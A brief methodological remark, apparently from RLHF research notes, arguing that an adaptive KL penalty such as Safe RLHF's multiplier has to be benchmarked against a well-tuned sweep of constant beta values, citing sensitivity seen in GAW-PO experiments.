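An adaptive β, like Safe RLHF's multiplier, needs to be compared with a careful sweep of constant values. Changing a constant β made a large difference in the *GAW-PO* experiments, so an adaptive penalty could easily appear to beat a fixed one because the fixed value was poorly chosen.
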